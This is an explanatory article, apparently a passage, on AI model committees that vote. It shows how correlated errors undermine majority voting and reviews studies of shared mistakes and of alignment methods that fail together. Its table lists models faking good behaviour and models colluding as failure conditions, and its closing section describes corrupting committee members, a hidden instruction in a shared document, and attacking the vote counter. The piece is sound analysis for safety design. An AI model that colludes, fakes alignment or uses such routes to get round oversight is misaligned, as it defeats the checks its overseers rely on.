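The figure of 2f + 1 still holds here, because the agents share an input and a trusted program counts their votes. The bigger problem with the mislabelling is that it leaves out the possibility that several models answer wrongly for a common reason, whereas machines that crash at random rarely crash together.

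The claimed error rate depends on there being no such reason. If n agents are each wrong with probability p, independently of one another, the probability of a wrong majority is

P = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents are wrong. For five agents and p = 0.05, this gives 0.116%. Patel and colleagues state that their defect rates follow directly from this formula, so the headline figure is a calculation and not a count of observed mistakes. For 13 agents, the formula actually gives about 1.0 per million instead of 3.4. With the default setting, moreover, three matching votes out of five settle the matter, so three matching mistakes would end the vote before the system added any agents.

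The paper also gives a formula for agents whose errors are related. With probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently:

P = (1 − ρ) × P(independent) + ρ × p

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. The second term is then 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the target. Yet the paper calls a correlation of 0.99 tolerable. This appears to be an algebra error, because the printed formula gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. For 13 agents, the highest correlation that meets the target is about 0.00005.

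### Three voters with a shared cause

A smaller example shows why a little correlation does so much harm. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The committee is wrong 2.8% of the time, much less often than any of its members.

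Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a common misconception, makes all three wrong on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, they err independently with probability q. Each voter is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

and q is about 0.0526. The majority is then wrong in

0.05 + 0.95 × (3q² × (1 − q) + q³) = 0.058

or 5.8% of cases. A test of each voter alone would find no difference between the two committees, but the second is wrong twice as often.

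| Number of voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding voters soon stops helping the second committee, because they can't outvote a mistake that they all make.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on conventional software in 1986. Programmers working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million tests. If two programs each fail on one test in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they should fail together on about one in a million. The 27 programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

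### How often language models err alike

Language models from different companies may have even more in common than those programs, because their developers use similar designs and overlapping training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

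| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for these factors. A committee of the best models from several companies may therefore be less varied than it looks. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

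Shared mistakes also weaken a committee that uses one model to grade the others. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

These figures don't show how often a whole committee is wrong, since they leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested an actual vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, because the weaker models outvoted it on some questions.

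The usual advice is to choose models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, published in November, tested it with 15 open models from five families. Pairs of models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers counted how often both accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

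p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when one kind of classifier read the models' activations, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

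The formula explains why variety helped so little. If both models wrongly accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would lower that share to 2.0%. Choosing a less accurate model for variety may therefore add more shared errors than the variety removes.

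Correlation also limits what a large committee can achieve. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the average of n votes is only as steady as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. In this formula, a correlation of 0.44 would have that effect. However many voters a designer adds, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 votes in this case.

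### Do alignment methods fail together?

The same question arises for the methods that developers use to make a model safe. Many developers combine several, hoping that one will work where another fails, an approach known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten methods each fail with probability 10%, and an accident happens only when all ten fail, the risk is one in 10 billion when the failures are independent but 10% when the methods always fail together.

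They compared seven methods, including these five:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak supervision:** a less capable supervisor provides the training signal for a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
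- **Activation editing:** developers find the patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

The table gives their judgement of which methods may fail under six conditions.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak supervision | Debate | Activation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
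| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| Models collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes wider harm | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

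The first three methods fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Adding AI feedback to human feedback may therefore provide less extra protection than it seems to. Debate and activation editing complement each other better, because at least one of them works under every condition except the last. That condition, which resembles the CoinRun agent's problem, threatens all five methods.

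The other two methods are iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. They share fewer weaknesses with these, but they are expensive or may produce less capable models, so companies have less reason to use them.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, without experiments, and call their analysis exploratory. In the text they describe iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as safe from both. Two methods that may fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so the table can't supply the correlation that a risk estimate would need. It is best read as a list of shared weaknesses to test for.

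### What committees are good for

Committees still mask scattered errors, such as an arithmetic slip that one model makes and the others don't. Even in the example with the shared cause, a committee of three was wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single voter, so voting removed almost half of the errors.

A committee also reveals disagreement, which a single answer can't. For example, the three voters could act only when they are unanimous and otherwise refer the question to a person.

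| | Independent errors | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Referred to a person | 27.0% | 14.2% |

This rule prevents nearly all wrong decisions when errors are independent, but it refers more than a quarter of the questions. With the shared cause, it prevents only the scattered errors, and because it refers fewer questions, the committee could look more trustworthy than it is.

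The Colombian results suggest that disagreement often contains useful information. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the majority was right on 84.3%. So when the vote was wrong, at least one member had the right answer about nine times out of ten. The vote couldn't identify that member, but a person who saw the split might have looked into it. In one example from Patel and colleagues, agents split three to two on how serious a reported security flaw was. The system added four agents and settled on "critical", and the split also prompted a human review.

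Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors even when the models agree. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim is false, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The operator can tell this without knowing which claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

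Finally, a committee makes it harder to gain control by corrupting one member. If a system with four models acts only when three agree, an attacker must control three to guarantee an action, although two are enough to block every action. This protection is strongest against attacks on individual members, such as tampering with the weights on one server. It is weaker against an instruction hidden in a document that all four models read, since the same text may work on several of them at once. The program that counts the votes also needs protection, because an attacker who controls it doesn't need any of the models' votes.
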